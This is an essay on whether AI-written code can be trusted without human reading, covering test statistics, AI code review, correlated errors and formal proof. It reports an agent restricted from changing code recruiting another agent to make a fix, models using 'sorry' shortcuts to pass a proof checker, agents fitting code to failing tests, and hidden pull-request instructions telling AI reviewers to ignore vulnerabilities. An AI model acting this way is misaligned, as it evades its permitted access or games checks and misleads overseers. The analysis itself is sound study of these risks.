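Datadog has published better evidence that tests can do more than reviewers. Its agents built Helix, which stores and passes on streams of messages and is compatible with an existing system called Kafka. The main test simulates the whole system and injects random faults, such as a disk failing halfway through a save. Each run takes about five seconds, and any failure can be replayed exactly. One run exposed a bug that lost data only if the disk failed at a particular moment. Keles and colleagues thought a reviewer might have caught it "on a good day". People still defined what Helix had to guarantee, strengthened the tests and approved the architecture, so someone understood a good deal about the system without reading every line.

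### What a run of passes can prove

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its users' requests. If a tester picks n requests at random and independently, the chance that the program handles all of them correctly is (1 − p)^n. When p is large, a long unbroken run of passes is unlikely. The tester can therefore ask how large p could be and still leave a 5% chance of such a run:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

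Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

| Passes without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Possible failures a day at a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
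| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A program that has passed 3,000 tests could still fail 1,000 times a day, though its team may well feel confident in it. A factory that runs 3,000 scenarios an hour could complete the number of tests in the bottom row in about six weeks, if nobody changed the code during that time.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. If the 3,000 passes come from running 30 scenarios 100 times each, they provide strong evidence about those 30 scenarios but little about any others. As a sample of what users do, they are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, so the bound rises to about 10%.

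The trials must also be representative, and scenarios that people think up may not be. Attackers are a worse problem because they choose their requests. A fault that affects one request in a million would hardly bother ordinary users, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time. This matters a great deal for software that controls access, such as StrongDM's.

The result is weaker still if the language model judge misses failures. If it detects only half of them, 3,000 apparent passes give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

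If an agent keeps writing new versions until one passes the scenarios, a faulty version can pass by chance. Suppose every version fails on 0.1% of requests, so that each has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random trials. If the agent tries 20 versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, even though all 20 are equally faulty. An agent that is told which scenarios failed can also fix only those and leave similar faults elsewhere, so the scenarios are no longer really held out. A team can avoid both problems by keeping some scenarios out of development and running them once, on the finished version. If that version fails, the next one needs a new set.

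### Evidence after release

Real use tests software on cases that nobody had to think of in advance. In a staged release, a company sends a small share of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. At a million requests a day, a 1% share is 10,000 requests. A version that fails on 0.1% of requests will cause about ten failures on the first day, compared with 1,000 in a full release, and the chance that it causes none is less than one in 10,000. If there are no failures on the first day, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 0.03% and the company can increase the share.

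A company can also send the new version copies of real requests without using its answers, so that mistakes don't affect customers. Datadog did this with another program its agents had built, a replacement for the database Redis. The program was as fast as Redis but used eight times as much memory. An agent with access to the measurements then cut its memory use by 87%, which would bring it roughly level with Redis.

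All this depends on monitoring, because a failure that nobody notices looks like a pass. Crashes and slow responses are easy to detect, but wrong answers often aren't. The shop's records look the same whether it holds an honest customer's order or stops a fraud. But someone watching the totals could have noticed that the rule held 200 of 1,000 orders before the shop opened abroad and 500 of 1,000 afterwards.

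If monitoring reveals a problem, the company can roll back to the previous version. This makes it reasonable to release code that might have faults, provided the damage would be small and reversible. Rolling back can't undo a password leak or a radiation overdose. It wouldn't help the shop either, because the customers had changed while the rule stayed the same.

### When failures must be extremely rare

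Some systems need failure rates so low that no practical amount of testing can establish them. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued this in 1993 about software on which lives depend. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If n in the 3/n formula counts hours instead of trials, a team would need three billion hours of operation without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than three centuries.

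Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. Engineers can extrapolate from the rate at which they find and fix bugs, but this still takes far too much testing when the target failure rate is so low. They can also have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is tiny, but showing independence to the required precision also takes an impossible amount of testing.

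This is a serious limit for aircraft controls and some medical devices, and a minor one for most online services, which can collect millions of trials a day and tolerate a few failures. Reading the code doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a billion either. Aviation authorities ask for test results and for evidence of how a company designed and checked its software, and some engineers add formal proof.

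### How far the compiler analogy goes

A compiler's track record carries over from one program to the next. Given the same source code and settings, it will normally produce the same output, and a fault that affects one programmer will probably affect others, who report it. An agent's output varies much more. In February 2026, StrongDM warned that scores from *AttractorBench*, its test of how well agents can build software from Attractor's specifications, were not yet fit for ranking agents, because it needed more runs to find out how much the results varied. Companies also replace their models every few months, and each new model needs a new track record.

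A compiler also has a defined correct output, as Keles and colleagues acknowledge. Testers can give the same program to several compilers and compare how the compiled programs behave. If the behaviour differs and the language definition allows only one answer, at least one compiler is wrong. Such methods have found hundreds of bugs in GCC, a widely used compiler, so programmers evidently don't need compilers to be perfect to trust them. But two agents given the shop's request to hold suspicious orders could write different rules without either being wrong.

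Longer specifications narrow this gap, but someone then has to check the program against them. AttractorBench's tests cover only about 30% of the items its specifications require. They leave out several features that testers would have to observe inside the running program or judge by eye, so an agent could score very well and still get those features wrong.

Defenders of testing reasonably reply that an agent's unpredictability matters only while it is writing the code. The finished code is an ordinary program that testers can examine in the same way whoever wrote it. Human programmers don't produce the same program twice either, and they have always worked from vague requests.

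This answers the objection that agents aren't repeatable, although each new version then needs its own evidence, and the agent's past successes provide little of it. It does less to answer the objection that the correct output isn't defined, since testers still need something to compare the program with. Datadog could compare its programs with Redis and Kafka, and StrongDM could check its copied services against the originals. A fraud check for a shop that has just opened abroad has no original to compare against, so someone has to know enough about the business to write a scenario in which an honest customer places an order at three in the morning.

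## The case that AI reviewers should replace human reviewers

A person who reads code may notice problems that nobody thought to test for, which is one reason programmers have reviewed each other's changes for decades. Now that agents write code faster than people can review it, some engineers want other agents to review it instead.

### Monperrus's argument

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer. Teams review code to find defects, keep the style consistent, spread knowledge and stay aware of what colleagues are changing. Monperrus thinks agents can do all of this faster and more cheaply. A human reviewer typically reads the changed lines, while an agent can take in the rest of the file, the tests and the history of every function involved. It can also write a fix, run the tests and explain the code to anyone at any hour.

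Many companies let AI write code but require a person to review it, which Monperrus calls a dead end. Finding subtle errors takes a lot of effort, so reviewers tend to approve code that looks tidy and passes its tests, and the company gets only the appearance of assurance. As AI agents write code faster, more changes wait for review and reviewers have less time for each one.

The last part of the argument is that human review takes too much time for what it finds. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, but human review takes as long as before. Monperrus believes that human review is already no longer worthwhile for routine changes.

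Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture, security-critical parts of regulated systems, and code for which a named person is legally accountable. People would also review changes that depend on requirements nobody has given the agents, and any change the agents flag as uncertain. Ordinary features, bug fixes and updates could merge with only the agents' approval.

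*The End of Code Review* draws on earlier work and reports no new experiment. Part of its evidence is that agents can resolve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software. Those tasks test whether an agent can fix a problem somebody has already noticed, but a reviewer has to notice it first. In a longer version of the paper, Monperrus concedes that claims about whether agents or people review better rest on "proxy evidence" until researchers compare them on changes with known defects.

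Monperrus also cites research at Microsoft showing that most review comments are not about defects, and infers that teams would catch almost as many bugs without human reviewers. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, uses the same research to argue that if people mostly use review to teach, share context and suggest better approaches, an AI that finds bugs replaces only part of it. Both could be right, since a team might drop human review without releasing more bugs, then discover a year later that nobody knows the code. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, no longer thinks people need to read every line, but wants a person to be responsible for each decision to release.

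### Results at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes the automated reviewer the company runs on nearly every pull request. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15–25. At $100 an hour, $20 would pay for 12 minutes of an engineer's reading.

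The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the AI review tool. Engineers mark less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. In one case the tool flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer said they would not have caught the problem.

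The rate of under 1% suggests that false alarms are rare, although engineers may ignore some bad findings without marking them. It does not measure how many bugs the tool misses. A reviewer that reported ten real bugs out of 100 and nothing else would have no incorrect findings but would miss 90% of the bugs. The rise to 54% does not measure missed bugs either, because it counts only the changes that received comments.

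Anthropic estimated retrospectively that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which comes closer to measuring misses. But the estimate covers only bugs that had already got past the company's engineers, so it shows what AI review could add to the existing process. To know what would happen without human reviewers, Anthropic would also have to count the bugs that people catch and the AI would miss, which are not in the sample because they never caused incidents.

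When Anthropic announced the tool in March 2026, it said that approving a change was "still a human call". In a later account, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, the company's deputy security chief, Clinton, writes that it now sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or critical parts. People check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards risky ones. A new AI reviewer can at first only post comments for people to approve, and the security team tests it by trying to get malicious changes past it.

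Clinton also cites the software company Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while it doubled the number of releases. This suggests that a company can stop requiring human approval for some changes without obvious harm, though Intercom may have made other improvements at the same time.

### Reviews of instruction files

AI reviewers did much worse in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026). The study covers instruction files, which tell coding agents in ordinary language how to behave in a particular codebase, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. The researchers collected 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in 2,246 popular GitHub projects. About 72% of the pull requests received no substantive review of the instructions.

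In 139 cases, both a person and an AI had reviewed an instruction file that AI had written. In 109 of them, or 78%, the person caught at least one concern that the AI had missed, so the AI could not have replaced the person without missing those concerns. This count leaves out anything the AI caught and the person missed, so it doesn't show which was the better reviewer overall.

Those AI reviewers might have done better with clearer instructions, so Yang and colleagues also ran a direct test. They checked past human review comments, discarded the mistaken ones and kept 1,912 concerns about 446 pull requests. They gave three AI reviewers each pull request and the whole codebase as it stood at the time. Two people judged whether each AI review raised the same concerns, and had to quote the passage that raised each one.

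| AI reviewer | Human concerns recovered | Share of 1,912 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 25 | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | 62 | 3.2% |
| OpenCode | 75 | 3.9% |
| All three together | 132 | 6.9% |

About a third of the human reviewers' concerns were about something missing from the file, such as a step the agent would need to take first. OpenCode raised 27 of these 648 concerns, more than either of the other two AI reviewers. People also questioned whether some rules should exist, which the AI reviewers hardly ever did. OpenCode praised one file for its correct folder structure, although the file referred to a folder that did not exist.

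The test was strict because the AI reviewers got no credit for valid concerns that people had not raised, and each reviewed every change only once. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were only a few sentences long. A second human reviewer would probably also have missed many of the first one's concerns, but the test didn't measure this. Still, the missed concerns mattered. Authors acted on 71% of those that all three AI reviewers missed, although the researchers had partly relied on authors' reactions to decide which concerns were valid.

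Instruction files are also harder for AI to review than ordinary code. A reviewer can run code to check for a suspected bug, but no test can settle whether an instruction is necessary or out of date. An AI reviewer may also load the file as instructions to itself and obey rules it is supposed to question. Yang and colleagues cite much better results on source code. Single tools found 20–32% of the known problems in one benchmark, and the best tool found 73–77% in another. These results differ too much for either to give a dependable estimate of how an AI reviewer would do at a particular company.

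Reviewing some code involves the same sort of question as reviewing an instruction file. The online shop's line of code that holds orders placed before 5 a.m. runs exactly as written, but a reviewer has to ask whether the shop should have that rule, and can't find out by running the code.

### When writer and reviewer make the same mistakes

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, released a survey in November 2026 in which 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

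In the same survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Verifying flags removes false alarms but can't reveal bugs the AI missed. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, so many of the others may not know how much their reviewers miss.

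An agent that reviews its own code may miss the same faults it missed while writing it. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes an agent makes are faulty. A reviewer who misses 20% of the faults lets 10 through, while one who misses 70% of the faults this agent typically makes lets 35 through.

The two figures could describe the same reviewer. A team that tested an AI reviewer on bugs made by human programmers might find that it missed 20% of them, and so expect 1% of changes to be faulty after review, when the true figure was 3.5%. A person who missed half of all faults would leave 2.5% of changes faulty, which is more than the team expected from the AI but less than the AI's actual 3.5%. A reviewer's overall error rate therefore matters less than how often it is wrong about the same things as the writer, which researchers call correlated error.

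People make correlated errors too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the idea that several versions of a program can vote to cancel out each other's mistakes. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random tests.

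The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But they failed together much more often than independent programs would have, and on some tests eight of the 27 failed at once. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble. Supporters of voting attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately.

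Monperrus and two coauthors have since repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). They used the same specification and obtained 48 working programs from five agent systems, in three programming languages. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 115 times.

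Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains all three. They instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through the points has a radius of 13. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

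Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which had produced more than half of all the failures. When two programs in a group had the geometry mistake, they outvoted the third.

Larger studies of language models have found similar results. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among the programs achieved less than half the improvement it would have if they had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all the versions.

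*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A team that picks the best available reviewer may therefore pick one that makes similar mistakes to the model that wrote the code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they erred at random on questions with four options, they would do so a third of the time.

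Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect on panels of AI judges, models that grade the work of other models. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts n judges with an average correlation of r into an equivalent number of independent judges:

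n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For ten judges this gives 10 / 2.89, about 3.5, which matches the researchers' figure. As the number of judges grows, the result approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.21, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

None of these studies measured how often an AI reviewer misses bugs in AI-written code, but they make it unsafe to assume that a second model provides an independent check. Monperrus lists this among the questions researchers still need to answer.

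### Making reviewers more independent

Monperrus's main remedy is to use several agents, ideally built on different models, and to merge a change only if all the agents agree. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that mixing models helps somewhat. A second review by the same model may also find something new, because models don't give the same answer every time. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that findings from reviews by the same model overlapped by only about 52%.

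Requiring all reviewers to agree, however, can block more good changes. If each of five reviewers independently objected to 5% of good changes, at least one would object to about 23% of them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that models can find errors in correct code, and that more detailed prompts may make this worse. If the writing agent then acts on a false objection, it may break code that worked. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) therefore judges a reviewer by whether the final program is more correct, counting what the review broke as well as what it fixed.

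Anthropic gives each of its review agents a narrow task and separate information. Clinton says this prevents them from sharing blind spots, but offers no measurements, and agents that run on the same model could easily share some. Separate agents can also work together in unintended ways. After a model upgrade, an Anthropic agent that could investigate faults but not change code asked another Claude agent to make the fix. A human review step caught this. Clinton concluded that companies should limit what agents can access rather than rely on instructions to keep them apart.

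Attackers can also hide instructions in a pull request for an AI reviewer to ignore a vulnerability. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this. Text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool other copies, so adding reviewers that use the same model may not help.

Giving reviewers better information may help more than adding reviewers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without a separate specification can only compare the code with itself. For example, an AI reviewer that sees only the line of a shop's code that checks the time of an order can confirm that the line holds orders placed before 5 a.m. If the reviewer also has a document stating that customers abroad must be able to order at any time, it can spot the conflict.

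Monperrus would leave a change to people if it depends on requirements that the agents don't have, but somebody must first notice this. The risk may not be visible in the code. Reviewers would normally have approved Anthropic's one-line change quickly, and an agent that hasn't been told the shop is about to open abroad has no particular reason to flag the line about the hour as uncertain.

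## The case that proof can replace understanding

An AI reviewer's opinion of code can be wrong for the same reasons as the code itself. Formal verification relies instead on a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, and a small, simple program checks the proof. Supporters think this could make it safe to run code that nobody has read.

### How a checked proof works

Verification starts with a formal specification, meaning one written in a language precise enough for a computer to process. For a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers, a and b, the specification is that the result must be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them.

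Then comes the program: if a > b, return a, otherwise return b.

The proof deals with the two branches separately. If a > b, the program returns a, which is at least a, greater than b, and equal to one of the two numbers. Otherwise b is at least a, and the program returns b, which meets the same conditions. These two cases cover every possible pair of numbers, whereas testing a million pairs would leave infinitely many untested.

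Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, breaks such a proof into small steps that each apply a fixed rule of logic. A part of Lean called the kernel checks each step and accepts the proof only if all of them follow the rules. If the proof wrongly stated that b is at least a in the first branch, the kernel would reject it.

Nobody has to understand the program or the proof for this to work, because the kernel checks only whether each step is valid. An AI model could write a 10,000-line program and a proof too long for anyone to read, and the kernel would check the proof in the same way. People would have to trust the kernel and understand the specification, which is three short conditions for the larger-number function.

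The kernel can also be small enough for people to read. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), recommends a kernel of a few thousand lines, cross-checked against independent versions in other languages. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If a bug in one kernel lets a false proof through, another may well reject it, which would expose the bug.

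### Why proof is getting cheaper

Until recently, proof was too expensive for nearly all software. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. According to the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day's work for each line of code. At that rate, an engineer who merged 800 lines of generated code in a day would create 400 days of proof work. Kleppmann guessed that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs. For most companies, bugs cost less than proof, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs.

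Kleppmann expects AI to change this, since language models are getting good at writing proofs. Made-up steps do little harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and thinks programmers could then ignore generated code as they ignore a compiler's output. The comparison with compilers works better for proof than for testing, because each program comes with its own proof even though an agent may write a different program every time.

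Yaron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street told people for 25 years that the firm wasn't interested in formal methods, the family of techniques that includes verification. In *Formal methods and the future of programming* (2026), Minsky announced that it was building a team to work on them. Agents have made proofs easier to write and made checking code a bigger bottleneck. Minsky had seen agents benefit from type systems, which are rules in a programming language that can exclude a whole class of errors everywhere in a program. He hopes that proofs will exclude more kinds of error in the same way.

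Minsky is more cautious than Kleppmann about doing without people. Jane Street has found that models still need human guidance on complex proofs. A programmer may know why a system works but not how to express this in a proof assistant, and the model can supply the technical part. In a talk summarised in Antithesis' *Now more than ever* (2026), Minsky also described code review as crucial for human understanding.

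De Moura's main evidence that proof is becoming practical is an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used data-compression program, in Lean. It then proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and decompressing the result returns the original. Claude had no special training in proving theorems. De Moura acknowledges that zlib is simpler than a database or a system spread over many computers, and that work to prove a faster version equivalent was still under way.

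### From single functions to real software

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, define "vericoding" as generating code and a proof of its correctness from a formal specification. They gave nine language models thousands of specifications in three languages. On most tasks, a model had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

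Counting a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to automatic solvers, whereas in Lean the models had to construct more of it themselves. The tasks were small, with typical solutions under 100 lines.

The researchers also had to prevent cheating. Lean lets programmers write "sorry" in place of a proof they plan to write later, and models sometimes used such shortcuts to get past the checker. A separate script therefore searched each solution for these shortcuts.

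The success rate in Lean has risen quickly from 27%. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95% of 423 Lean specifications from the benchmark. Better models account for only part of the rise, because GPT-5.4 could also make up to 50 calls per task and search Lean's library of mathematics.

Newer benchmarks are closer to ordinary software development. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build whole verified codebases. It gives no credit for proving part of a specification, because the code may violate the unproved part. *SWE-Proof* (2026) adds formal specifications and proofs to 500 real problems from SWE-bench, and identifies writing the specification as the main unsolved difficulty. *VeriContest* (2026), which uses 1,006 problems from programming competitions, found that models had trouble with both specifications and proofs.

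### A proof that few people understand

Mathematicians already rely on computer-checked results that they have not had time to understand. One such result concerns the Fourier transform, which converts a signal such as a sound recording into the frequencies it contains. Since 1965 computers have calculated it with the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N × log N operations for N samples. Nobody knew whether any method could avoid the log N factor.

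On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that roughly N × √(log N) operations are enough to compute a Fourier transform of size N, and that no method can do substantially better. The paper is 41 pages long, but the statement that Lean checked is short. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that an operation takes two values that are already available, multiplies each by any constant and adds the results. The proof concerns the smallest number of these operations that computes the transform exactly. Readers who understand these definitions can understand what OpenAI proved without following the proof.

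They can also check it themselves. Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the Lean proof on an Apple computer, which took about four hours. Ikesan found no unfinished steps or added assumptions. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, the check failed, as it should.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is evidence against it, although people may need years to understand the proofs. The mathematician David Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, wrote that most OpenAI employees did not understand the papers in the company's October release. That release contained 722 manuscripts. According to thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI later withdrew three,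 all from a group without Lean proofs.

People who rely on the checker can still miss what a proof contains. On the same day as the Fourier result, OpenAI published a paper on how fast computers can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that an intermediate step was relevant to a problem open since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not announced this, and that Zamir could not tell whether anyone there had noticed.

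Readers also have to compare the checked statement with the claim in the paper. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that the main theorem on matrices allows division, but its Lean version covers only methods that don't divide. The Fourier theorem counts operations but not the time a computer spends moving data. With a million samples, the old count is roughly 20 million operations and the new one roughly 4.5 million. The new method could therefore reduce operations by a factor of four or five at most, and its unknown constants might cancel that gain. Maier expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the old method.

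### What a proof leaves open

Suppose a team asks an agent for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The agent can easily prove this, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof.

The team could also require the output to be as long as the input, but then the program could return a list of zeros. If the output also had to contain the same values as the input, the program could still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 1, 3]. To rule this out, the specification must require each number to appear as many times in the output as in the input.

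Even that specification doesn't require the program to be fast. A program could satisfy it by trying every possible order until it found the right one, which would take up to 3.6 million attempts for ten numbers and more than two quintillion for twenty.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of tasks that models had solved, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from their source. Some models had satisfied weak specifications with trivial solutions. The zlib theorem would also allow a trivial solution, since a compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would satisfy it without saving any space. But Claude's version also had to pass zlib's existing tests, which would probably have caught this.

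De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". This is true in the sense that no agent can get an invalid proof past a sound checker, but an agent can still meet a specification in a way its author never intended.

Security often depends on properties that nobody thought to specify. De Moura describes encryption software whose running time varies with the secret key, so an attacker can learn about the key by timing the software. A proof that the software encrypts messages correctly would not reveal this flaw. A proof about timing would, but somebody has to know enough about such attacks to ask for one.

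Proofs also rest on assumptions about the world outside the program, for instance that a disk has saved the data it reports as saved. If the assumption is false, the theorem is still valid but no longer describes the system. Assumptions can also contradict one another, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. De Moura reports that a team verifying Rabia, a method for getting computers to agree, found an inconsistency in an earlier verification that two separate tools had missed.

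The online shop could prove that its code holds every order placed between midnight and 5 a.m., but the code would still hold honest customers' orders from abroad. The shop can't prove that the code holds exactly the fraudulent orders, because nobody can define fraud in terms of the data the shop has when an order arrives. It could prove narrower statements, for example that the code never charges a customer for an order on hold, and these would remain true after the shop opened abroad.

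Nobody can read rules stored as weights either. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the researchers behind the vericoding benchmark, proposes that AI systems export what they have learned into ordinary code and prove that the code is safe. He conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to export a larger share of their knowledge. The exported code would still need a specification, and writing one is the hard part for a fraud check or a spam filter.

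### Whether people can judge a specification

Supporters of proof accept that the specification is now the main difficulty. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, recommends letting the verifier check the answer while a person checks the question. Kleppmann notes that writing a specification takes expertise but is much easier than writing a proof by hand. De Moura adds that a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. AI models could draft specifications and explain them in plain language, and Kleppmann considers the risk that the translation loses some meaning manageable.

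This plan depends on people noticing when a specification is wrong. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed each of 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, ten short functions with AI-generated assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't, so it works as a small specification. Each of the 26 functions in the experiment had one correct assertion and one incorrect one.

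Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. More experienced programmers did no better. Average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and was no higher when participants were right. Those who caught an incorrect assertion took about 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted it.

One of the functions, has_close_elements, receives a list of numbers and a threshold, and should return True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. The researchers give an example of an assertion that a model might write for it. With the variables renamed, so that x and y are two numbers from the list and "ret" is the function's result, it reads:

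`assert (not ret) or any(abs(x - y) < threshold for x in numbers for y in numbers if x != y)`

It means either the result is False, or two different numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. This looks reasonable but contains two mistakes.

The condition `x != y` is meant to stop the assertion from comparing a number with itself, but it compares values instead of positions in the list. Suppose the list is [1, 5, 5] and the threshold is 0.5. The two fives differ by 0, so the function should return True. The assertion skips them because they are equal, finds no other close pair, and raises an error even though the function correctly returned True.

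The other mistake is that the assertion would accept a function that always returns False, just as the weak sorting specification accepted the empty list. An agent that had to prove its code against this assertion would fail with a correct program and could succeed by changing the program to always return False. De Moura argues that failed proofs expose wrong assumptions, but this works only if someone investigates the failure before the agent changes the code to fit the specification.

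For this function, 77% of participants recognised the correct assertion, but fewer than 18% spotted the incorrect one. The pattern reversed for another function, match_parens, where 82% spotted the incorrect assertion and 18% recognised the correct one.

Kaufman and colleagues preregistered a prediction that explanations in plain English would help. Some participants saw an accurate comment on the assertion, while others saw a flawed comment or none. Comments did not help overall, even when they were accurate. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when there was no comment, yet they felt more confident (4.25 out of 5 instead of 3.99). Their accuracy was significantly lower than with accurate comments, but not significantly lower than with no comment. This counts against the idea that AI can make specifications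 safe for people to approve just by explaining them.

Suppose an AI model writes 100 assertions, of which 90 are correct. Reviewers as accurate as the participants would accept about 67 of the correct assertions and five of the ten incorrect ones. About 7% of the accepted assertions would then be wrong, compared with 10% before the review, and the reviewers would have rejected about 23 correct ones.

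The experiment used assertions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The functions were short and self-contained, and Kaufman and colleagues expect longer code to make the task harder.

But people can judge a specification by testing it as well as by reading it. *VeriContest* also tested its specifications on correct and incorrect outputs. A sorting specification that accepted an empty list as the answer for [3, 1, 3] would fail such a test.

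## How learned rules and generated code fail when nobody evaluates them

Software is brittle if it behaves correctly under the conditions people checked and fails under others. For example, a test can catch a failure on an empty list only if somebody thought of that case. Software can become brittle in several ways, and a check that works well against one may be useless against another.

### Shortcuts

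Rats in one experiment learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they had seemed to be distinguishing subtle shades of colour that rats can barely see. When the researchers controlled for smell, the rats' apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues retell this story in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) because trained models do much the same. They define a shortcut as a rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails on data that differ from it, usually because the rule relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer.

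In one simple example, a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when position didn't indicate the answer. It had learned to use the shapes' positions and ignore what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that the network should use shape instead.

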